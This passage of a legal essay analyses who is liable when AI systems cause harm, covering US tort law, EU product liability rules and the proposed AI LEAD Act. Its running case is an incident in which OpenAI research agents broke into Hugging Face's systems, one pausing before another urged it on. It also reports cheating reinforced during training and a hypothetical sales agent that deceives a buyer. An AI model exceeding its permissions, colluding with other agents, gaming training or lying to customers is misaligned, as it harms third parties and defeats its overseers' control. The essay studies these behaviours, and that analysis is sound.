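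The suit seeks an injunction, not damages for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law does not allow private plaintiffs to recover damages. Negligence would also suit the nonprofits' aim poorly, because courts usually ask whether someone was careful enough in carrying out an activity and rarely whether they should have done it at all. But an order halting a whole industry's research is a lot to ask of one trial judge. California courts can decline to apply this statute when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and the defendants will surely ask the judge to decline here.

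Four days later California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. The state can seek civil penalties without proving what any particular victim lost. Much of its complaint still reads like a negligence case. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about AI hacking for years, knew that its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and then missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out when other major AI companies faced similar problems (Farrell, 2026, in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

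### Why nobody may owe the victim anything

If Hugging Face sued for damages, products liability would probably not help it, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed its research model. OpenAI was using the model only inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran on a model that was on the market, but these copies were running in-house with reduced safeguards, so they were not quite the product customers get. Ramakrishnan finds similar gaps for open-source release and private access to models.

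In a negligence suit, Hugging Face could make a good case for breach from OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and July. But its loss was probably purely economic, and courts are wary of such claims because one careless act can cost huge numbers of people money, with no obvious place to limit liability. In 2015 a gas storage field near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted almost four months and drove thousands of households from their homes. Local businesses sued for lost trade, and in 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents had damaged its servers, but the same court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages were not a trespass if they neither harmed a computer nor impaired its operation.

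Hacking statutes allow a victim to recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but they were written for human hackers and typically require that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. Cohen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the main federal statute applies to a company whose agent acted without human direction.

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). AB 316 does not create a new kind of claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST relies heavily on the statute in its suit against OpenAI, but it must still persuade a judge that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems.

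To illustrate the gap, suppose a used-van dealer rents an AI sales agent from its developer and tells it to sell as many vans as possible. The dealer's records show that one van still has its original, failing engine. The agent reads the records but tells a baker that the engine is new, and she pays $20,000 for a van worth $8,000.

If the dealer is solvent, the baker can recover the $12,000 from it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and it rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the dealer is bankrupt, the baker could sue the developer, but she cannot prove fraud because nobody there knew anything about the van. Negligence and products liability generally exclude a purely financial loss like hers. A human salesman who told the same lie would owe her the money personally. Ramakrishnan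 calls this problem a "remedial black hole".

### A duty modelled on crimes and intentional torts

Ramakrishnan would close the gap by changing negligence law in two steps. The first is to widen developers' duty of care. They would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate wrongs such as fraud or assault) if a human did them, even if the victim suffers only financial or emotional harm.

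In the baker's case, a court would first compare the agent with a human salesman. A person commits fraud by making a statement he knows is false and wants the listener to rely on, if the listener reasonably relies on it and loses money. The agent had just read records that contradicted its answer, and it gave that answer to close the sale. A salesman who did this would have committed fraud, so the developer's duty would cover the baker's $12,000.

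The court would then ask whether the developer had been careless. It would consider whether the developer had trained the agent not to deceive customers and tested it in sales conversations where lying would help make the sale. A developer that had taken all reasonable precautions would owe no damages, even though its agent had lied.

Suppose the agent has a billion sales conversations a year and defrauds the customer in one of every million, taking $12,000 each time. That is 1,000 frauds and $12 million in losses. Extra training that costs $2 million and prevents half the frauds would save customers $6 million, so by the modern version of Hand's test a reasonable developer would pay for it. Under existing law, the developer might owe these customers nothing, in which case it would save $2 million by skipping the training.

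Courts would worry about allowing unlimited claims. Fraud law is somewhat reassuring, because it has compensated purely financial losses for centuries without that result. The comparison with human wrongdoing would also exclude most complaints, such as one from an investor who lost money on an agent's honest but mistaken forecast.

Deciding what an agent knew is harder. If the dealer's records had said nothing about the engine and the model had made up its answer, the baker would have lost just as much. But she might recover nothing, because a salesman who honestly believed what he said would not have committed fraud. Courts would need a way to tell a lie from a hallucination, perhaps by looking at what information the agent had and any reasoning it wrote down. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have suggested avoiding such questions by judging AI systems by objective standards,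 because the systems have no intentions. That would help the baker, but it would remove the limit that makes Ramakrishnan's duty manageable.

### Inferring carelessness from the model's behaviour

The baker would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and the evidence is on the developer's servers. Few lawyers would litigate over training records for $12,000. Ramakrishnan's second step, his malfunction rule, would let a jury infer breach from the model's behaviour. The rule would apply if that behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or crime, as the agent's lie does, or if it clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect of a safe system.

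The baker would then need little more than the transcript and the dealer's records to get her case to a jury. The developer could respond with evidence of how it trained and tested the model, and the jury could accept that the developer had been careful. The rule would matter less in the Hugging Face case than against a developer that publishes nothing, because OpenAI has published a long account of what went wrong.

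A developer whose agent serves a billion customers a year and deceives one in a million might be doing far better than human sales staff, but it would still face 1,000 transcripts a year that each look damning on their own. If juries always inferred carelessness from such transcripts, negligence law would amount to strict liability. A judge could reduce this risk by making sure jurors also hear how often the agent lies and how often a competitor's agent does.

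The malfunction rule alone would get the baker to a jury, but negligence does not compensate her kind of loss. She also needs the wider duty, which many victims could not afford to enforce without the malfunction rule.

### Treating developers like employers

Another approach is vicarious liability, under which employers pay for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers hired and supervised them carefully. In 2020 Anat Lior proposed applying a similar rule to people and companies that use AI. If that rule applied to developers, the baker would only have to show that the agent had defrauded her.

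A strong argument for this is that it treats human and artificial workers alike. If a company must pay for frauds by its salespeople but not by its AI agents, it has a reason to replace the salespeople with agents, even if the agents lie more. The doctrine might also cover the Hugging Face break-in. Employers can be liable for an employee's crime if it foreseeably grows out of the job, and the agents broke in to do better on a task that OpenAI had set them.

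It is less clear who the employer is. The van dealer gave the agent its instructions and took the profit, which makes the dealer the more natural employer, but the dealer is bankrupt. The developer is more like a college that trained a salesman, because it shaped how the agent behaves but never saw the instructions. A court could hold both responsible, but that would stretch the analogy with employment.

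Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have committed a tort. A court could use the human definition of fraud, but to find carelessness it would have to decide what a reasonable AI agent would have done, which Ramakrishnan calls the baseline problem. Diamantis's comparison of accident rates is one answer, though it works better for cars than for conversations. The doctrine also would not cover a developer that let thieves steal a model, because the carelessness would be in the developer's own security, not in anything an agent did.

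The choice affects the developer's incentives less than it affects who pays for the remaining frauds. In the van example, a developer liable for every fraud would still spend $2 million to save $6 million. Under vicarious liability it would also pay for the 500 frauds that remain, while under Ramakrishnan's rule the customers would bear that loss if the developer took reasonable care.

### Law as the agent's rulebook

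*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how agents should be designed. It argues that developers should build agents that obey a broad set of laws and refuse a user's orders to break them. Under this proposal, the law would impose duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would give developers a financial reason to build such agents, because developers could be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Developers would then draw much of their alignment specification from criminal and tort law.

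A company that trains its agents to follow existing law does not have to invent its own morality for them, because legislatures and courts have already written the rules and argued over thousands of borderline cases. For example, a developer could turn a ban on hacking into training tasks whose answers are on a system the agent has no permission to enter. The grader would give more credit for stopping and reporting failure than for getting the correct answer by breaking in.

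OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training reinforced the cheating. The company's agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible.

The July records suggest that ignorance of the rule was not the main problem. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another noted that its instructions did not cover a real outside company, and it paused. A third then posted a message that told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. To find this weakness, a developer would have to test whether an agent still obeys the law when the task is failing and other agents are urging it on, because asking the model whether hacking is illegal would not reveal it.

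Even an agent that always tried to obey the law would face hard questions about what the law requires. Recording a phone call with only one party's consent is generally legal in New York and often a crime in California. Security researchers break into systems with the owner's permission, using the same skills as criminals, so a model trained never to break in couldn't help them do this. A model that did help would need to check who had given permission and for which systems, and not accept another agent's approval as permission.

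## The European Union's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and a company that makes a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. This settles for European courts whether a chatbot is a product, which American courts are still arguing over. The directive covers products that first go on sale or into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs older products.

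Today's chatbots therefore start out under the old rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. But a product counts as new once its maker substantially modifies it, and a software update can be enough. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must change or increase the danger. A chatbot that gets a new model every few months could soon come under the new rules, although its developer might argue that it had foreseen the upgrades.

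### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

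Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria will be late. Its government took comments on a draft until 12 November and had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot invoke a directive against a company until the state has written it into national law. An Austrian harmed by a new chatbot in January would probably have to sue under the old Austrian law or sue Austria for missing the deadline. Courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

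### Software as a product

The directive covers software however a company supplies it, including software that customers access over a network or rent as a service, according to its recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles). OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" would therefore not exclude ChatGPT from the directive. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would also treat AI systems as products.

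Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's answer. The injured person would reply that nobody wrote the answer in advance, and that the harm came from running the software, which the recitals recognise as a way software can cause damage. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas it expresses, and European courts may find it just as hard to apply.

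The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If a small company builds a counselling app on a large developer's model and the model is defective, an injured user can claim the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the app's design, or the app maker's instructions, caused the defect. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable, so a victim may not have to sue abroad.

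The rules can apply to a model that a company never sells, because they cover anyone who makes a product for their own use. But the first use must be commercial and take place in the EU, which would exclude most models that American developers run only in the United States.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, except that a European court asks what the public at large may expect. That wording may help bystanders, such as someone attacked by a chatbot user.

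The court considers all the circumstances, including the needs of the product's intended users, any ability it has to keep learning after release, and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, for example by children. Warnings cannot make a dangerous product safe, and a company cannot exclude its liability by contract, so OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use in *Raine* would carry little weight. A court may reduce an award if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. If a defective chatbot helped cause a shooting, the developer would owe the victims the full amount, whereas in California a jury could assign most of the non-financial loss to the gunman.

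According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This suits language models, since developers do not choose most of a model's dispositions one by one.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product leaves their control. But a company that can still send updates still controls the product, so it is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harm that results from a missing safety update. The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the kind of update this rule covers. A developer that hosts its own chatbot never gives up control. A user who downloads a model and ignores an available safety update may receive less compensation.

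### How an injured person proves the case

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways.

Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the judge can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. Disclosure of this kind is routine in American litigation but new in parts of Europe. Reed Smith says that many member states do not treat advice from in-house lawyers as privileged. A developer could therefore have to disclose a memo in which its legal staff discuss whether to train away a behaviour.

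The court presumes that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would do something similar in American negligence law. Courts also presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

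Another presumption is especially well suited to AI. If a claimant still finds it excessively difficult after disclosure to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because the technology is complex, the court must presume whichever of them she has shown to be likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or how its workings make her case hard to prove. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which the directive may not allow.

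### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. For software that the manufacturer keeps updating, this includes discoveries made after release.

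Developers could hardly use this defence for sycophancy or for encouraging delusions, because OpenAI described both in 2025. They might argue instead that nobody could have found the conversation in which the model failed. Germany's highest civil court rejected a comparable argument in 1995, after a cracked mineral-water bottle exploded. Bottlers knew that bottles could have such cracks, so it did not matter if no inspection could find every one. The defence is more promising when the kind of failure is entirely new, as it might be in an unprecedented AI disaster.

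Member states can keep an existing rule against the defence, or introduce one for particular categories of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that are keeping the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft continues to exclude it. A government worried about advanced AI could try to remove the defence for only the most capable models, after notifying the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

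### Who can recover, and for what

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for work. Victims can claim resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether they can also claim for pain and suffering.

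The rules do not allow claims for pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. Under these rules, the baker who bought a van because an agent lied to her would get nothing from the agent's developer. Hugging Face would also get nothing, because companies cannot claim.

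Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability. Germany's old statute limited liability for injuries from one defect to €85 million, and the damages from a faulty chatbot with millions of users could plausibly exceed that.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Posting the software in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial activity. Charging for it does, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data that the maker uses for more than improving the software. A hobbyist who publishes a small model is therefore exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights while selling a hosted version, especially if its licence restricts what users may do. Anyone who builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's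 defects.

### A chatbot that worsens psychosis

In an invented case, a freelance translator in Munich, Germany, had a psychotic episode some years ago and takes medication. In March 2027 she starts telling a chatbot, launched that January, that her neighbours send her messages through the radiators. The chatbot helps her decode the messages and suggests that her medication is dulling her perception. She stops taking the medication, spends six weeks in hospital and loses €12,000 in income.

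Her psychosis is a recognised illness, so the damage qualifies if her doctors certify that she got worse. She must then show that the product was defective. The developer would struggle to argue that her use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI's estimate implies that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or mania.

Her transcript may be enough to establish an obvious malfunction. The developer would answer that clinicians often disagree about a chatbot's replies, whereas nobody disputes that an exploding bottle is faulty. That answer is plausible for the talk about radiators but weak for the remark about medication. If the judge were still unsure, the claimant could ask for the developer's test results on users with delusions, and if the developer refused, the court would presume a defect.

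Causation would normally be hard to prove in Germany, where judges must be convinced enough to silence reasonable doubt. Psychosis has many causes, and the claimant was already vulnerable. If the court accepts that ordinary proof is excessively difficult, she only has to show that the chatbot's defect is a likely cause. The transcript helps her again, because it shows the chatbot encouraging her to stop her medication, which is a common cause of relapse.

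| | Under the directive | In an American negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The chatbot lacked the safety the public may expect | The developer failed to take reasonable care |
| The developer's records | Disclosure if necessary and proportionate | Broad discovery before trial |
| Causation | Sometimes presumed, and "likely" can be enough | More likely than not, with some leniency once carelessness is plain |
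| Careful testing and training | No defence in itself | Often the main defence |
| Possible award | Losses and, in Germany, a fairly modest sum for pain and suffering | Losses, a jury's award for pain and suffering, and possibly punitive damages |

The directive lowers the plaintiff's burden of proving causation from the demanding German standard to roughly the one an American plaintiff starts with, so it helps her less on causation than it first appears to. Her larger advantage is that she doesn't have to identify any precaution the developer should have taken. But she would probably win much less money than an American jury might award, so a developer with users on both continents may still worry more about lawsuits in California.

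### Training for a safe product instead of a careful process

A developer can defend a negligence suit with evidence that it consulted psychiatrists, tested the model and added training. That evidence would not defeat the translator's product liability claim if the finished chatbot still fell short of what the public is entitled to expect. The developer therefore has more reason to care about how often the model fails in real use than about how its preparations would look to a jury.

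How far the directive goes beyond negligence law depends on what the public may expect of a chatbot. Suppose a model encourages a user to abandon psychiatric medication in one of every 10,000 relevant conversations, while competing models do so in one of every 100. If the public may expect this never to happen, the developer still pays damages for these rare failures, which gives it a reason to keep training the model or to steer such users towards other help. If the public may expect only the standard of a good current model, the developer owes nothing, and the result is close to that of a negligence suit. The directive does not settle which expectation applies. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so improving a model does not by itself make the previous version defective.

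A defect in a model also affects everyone who uses it, unlike a crack in one bottle. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that if some pacemakers in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat the others as defective without examining each one. The new directive's recitals keep this rule and link it to products that people expect to be especially safe. If courts extended the rule to chatbots, one finding against a model could help thousands of other claimants, and the developer would want to retrain or withdraw the model at once.

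The directive also weakens developers' incentive not to look for problems, an incentive that punitive damages create in America. In Europe a developer is liable for a discoverable defect whether or not it looked for one. But bad test results can still help a claimant prove the defect.

Overcaution may be a bigger problem under the directive than under negligence law. Hand's formula takes lost usefulness into account, but the directive's list of circumstances for judging whether a product is defective does not mention it. The recitals also define a defect by a lack of safety, not by fitness for use. A judge could still reason that the public accepts some risk from a helpful product, but a developer that wants to avoid liability has a reason to make its model refuse questions about medication.

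### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission originally proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, roughly what Americans call negligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability, a tougher standard, for operators of high-risk AI systems. In its proposal of 28 September 2022, the Commission instead left each country's fault rules in place and tried to make fault claims easier to prove.

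The proposed AI Liability Directive, in the text that EU Monitor reproduces, defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law", to protect interests such as life, property and fundamental rights. Developers would have had to work out what to train for from other laws, above all the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI safety.

The proposal's main contribution was a presumption of causation. If a developer had skipped a legally required test and its model then gave harmful advice, the claimant would have had to prove that the developer skipped the test and that the advice injured her. The court would then have presumed that skipping the test led to the advice, provided this was reasonably likely. Weil thinks American plaintiffs will struggle to prove that link. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied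 only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before a suit began.

National governments were the main obstacle to the proposed AI Liability Directive. Bertuzzi (2024), in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*, reports that France and other states complained of conflicts with national law, overlap with the product rules and a lack of actual court cases. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a liberal member of Parliament who made a similar point, citing stakeholders who knew of no case that existing law didn't cover. But an impact assessment for Parliament in September 2024 found the proposal still necessary because the product rules leave out many kinds of harm, as LexBlog notes.

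Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) defends the proposal but finds serious weaknesses in it. The proposal's thresholds were vague, and it didn't settle what fault and foreseeability mean when an AI system causes the harm. It also excluded harm from human decisions that an AI system had only informed, although people often follow such advice without checking it.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal was already in trouble. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that it would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her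 criticism is fair because the proposal's terms were vague, but withdrawing it left 27 different sets of fault rules in place. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and a "Wild West approach", as Wiggin reports. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

The break-in at Hugging Face reopened the argument a year later. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the rules to cover the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That would address a gap, since the victim was a company and the main attacker was a model that OpenAI never sold. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act relies on fines.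 Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, had argued in an interview a few days earlier that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

### What fault law and the AI Act still offer

People whom the new directive does not help can still sue under national fault law, which can cover companies, professional property and violations of privacy, but the outcome depends on the country. France's civil code makes people liable for damage they cause through their fault and does not exclude purely financial loss, so the baker could recover from the agent's developer there if she proved that it had been careless. In Germany she would probably fail, because the general rule protects interests such as health and property but not wealth as such. Physical injury claims are easier to bring in Germany, where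 courts since a 1968 case about contaminated chicken vaccine have generally required a manufacturer to prove that it was not careless once the victim has shown a defect.

A breach of the AI Act can support either kind of claim. Under the product rules, courts presume the product was defective if the broken safety rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Under fault law, according to Verfassungsblog, judges can use the Act's obligations as benchmarks for the care a company should have taken. American courts treat safety statutes similarly under negligence per se.

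The Act's most detailed duties cover high-risk systems and include risk management, data governance and human oversight. Legislators have postponed these duties. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to eight listed areas of use, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

If a developer releases an emergency triage system in January 2028 without the required risk management, for example, and a patient dies after waiting too long, the family can cite the breach and the court may presume a defect. If the same death happens in 2027, the duty does not yet apply, and the family must prove the defect another way. Many other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, mostly cause discrimination or lost income, and victims of those harms would need fault law even after the duties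 begin.

A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the postponement makes little difference to the translator. Other parts of the Act already apply. Chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI system since August 2026, but she would have to persuade a judge that this rule exists to prevent psychiatric injury. The Act's ban on manipulative AI fits her injury better because it concerns significant harm. However, it covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and a developer would say that it never intended its model's flattery to make anyone ill.

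The developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include a loss of control over the model. This duty is the closest the Act comes to a rule against catastrophe. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). It is uncertain whether an injured person could use a breach of this duty to establish a defect, because a court would first have to accept that a duty to protect society as a whole also protects individuals.

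## The AI LEAD Act in the US Senate

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, is the closest American counterpart to the European directive. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it has made little progress since. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people harmed by them sue the developers in federal court. It also proposes a definition of a trained model's design, which American courts have barely begun to define.

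### Progress and successors

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracking page, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. The bill appears to have no companion in the House. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so someone else would have to reintroduce it.

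In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would impose much the same liability on developers as the AI LEAD Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). SB 3502, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, uses almost the same wording as the Act on careless design.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress turned its attention to AI agents. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley's plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than carelessness because it usually means ignoring a known danger. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,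 lawmakers say*). In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Gaps in liability law matter more if the government relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

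### Four grounds for suing a developer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to remove mould from his bathroom. It tells him to mix bleach with vinegar, and the chlorine gas damages his lungs. S. 2937 would give him four grounds for suing the developer. For each, he would have to show that a failing by the developer or in the product was a proximate cause of his injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible.

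Under the bill, a plaintiff could claim that a developer failed to take reasonable care in designing its chatbot. The plaintiff would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design that could have reduced or avoided the risk when the developer released the chatbot. They would also have to show that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without that design. They would not need to identify an alternative if the chatbot's design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define.

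A claim about inadequate warnings requires proof that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the science of the time, and that a reasonable warning could have reduced it. Developers need not warn of open and obvious risks, so the developer would argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. If the user were under 18, the court would presume that the risk was not obvious to him.

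An express warranty is a factual claim or promise about a product. If the developer had advertised that chemists check its household advice, the man would have to prove that the claim was false and that the lack of checking led to his injury, but not that the developer was careless. Because the definition covers any material, positive description of a product, plaintiffs might try to treat rules in OpenAI's Model Spec as warranties. OpenAI could answer that the Model Spec describes its aims and that it has openly admitted its models fall short of them.

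The last ground is strict liability. The man would have to prove that the chatbot was defective when the developer released it, and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in foreseeable ways. The developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

The bill attaches the alternative-design requirement only to the claim of careless design. Read literally, it would let the man avoid the requirement by relying on strict liability. A developer would object that this makes the requirement pointless, and a court might still ask for an alternative design when deciding whether the chatbot was defective. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, points out that the bill leaves open what counts as a defect in software. Strict liability, the most attractive ground for plaintiffs, therefore gives developers the least guidance about what to train for.

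The bill would also make careless design easier to prove. A jury could infer a defect without knowing exactly what it was, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes. Lanphear objects that a model's behaviour varies so much with its prompt and setting that hardly any outcome is ordinary. This objection is fair for a disputed remark about someone's mental health, but weak for advice to mix bleach with vinegar.

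Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates a safety statute would automatically be defective with respect to the danger the statute addresses, whereas European courts would only presume a defect. If a court applied this rule to California's SB 243, a companion chatbot without the required suicide protocol would be defective in that respect, but a family that sued would still have to prove causation.

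### Deployers, claimants and deadlines

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system. Deployers would be liable as developers if they changed a system's purpose or design in a way its developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, or if they intentionally misused it and caused harm. A clinic that retrained a customer-service model to prescribe drugs could be liable on the first ground.

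A blameless deployer would normally not be liable. But according to the section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, it may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give businesses a reason to avoid models from developers that might be unable to pay.

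Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. Courts could award damages and legal fees and issue injunctions, and the US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties. Fee awards would help people with small claims, such as the baker who lost $12,000 on a van.

The bill would bar developers from using their terms of service to make users give up their rights, to rule out a court or procedure, or to limit liability unreasonably. This would probably invalidate clauses that forbid class actions or send every dispute to private arbitration.

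Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The period would not run while a claimant was under 18, so someone who discovered both at 14 could sue until turning 22. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the suit was filed afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) identifies possible due process and fairness problems with applying the bill to past harm. A suit over an old model cannot change how the developer trained it, but a developer that expected the bill to pass would have a reason to take more care now.

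Unlike federal proposals to override state liability law, S. 2937 would displace state rules only where they conflict with it and would let states offer stronger protection. Barnes & Thornburg thinks that classifying AI systems as products would rule out a Section 230 defence, but the bill doesn't mention Section 230, so developers could still raise it. According to the bill's findings, the framework does not implicate "expressive speech", but a court could still decide otherwise under the First Amendment.

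### Which injuries count

The bill defines harm more broadly than negligence law or the European directive. Its definition covers physical injury, illness, death and damage to property other than the product itself, as well as financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The baker could therefore claim her $12,000 from the sales agent's developer if she proved one of the four grounds.

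Harm also includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Lanphear asks what this means and how anyone would show it. The phrase might cover a chatbot that persuades a teenager to cut himself off from his family. If so, developers would have a reason to train models not to manipulate users, even when the manipulation makes nobody ill. The grammar leaves it unclear whether emotional distress must also be highly offensive to count as harm.

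The AI LEAD Act would cover mass deaths, because each death is a harm and the bill sets no upper limit on damages. But its main liability section requires proof that harm has already occurred, so nobody could use that section to stop a developer from releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

The bill is unclear about whether it covers unreleased models. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, as OpenAI did with the research model that attacked Hugging Face. But strict liability and the proof of an alternative design both depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had never sold or distributed that model. A victim might argue that removing the model's safeguards was manifestly unreasonable, but a court could decide that the bill covers only released products.

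Hugging Face would also have difficulty suing because the Act does not list businesses among those who may sue, even though the heading of its section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

### An alternative design for learned weights

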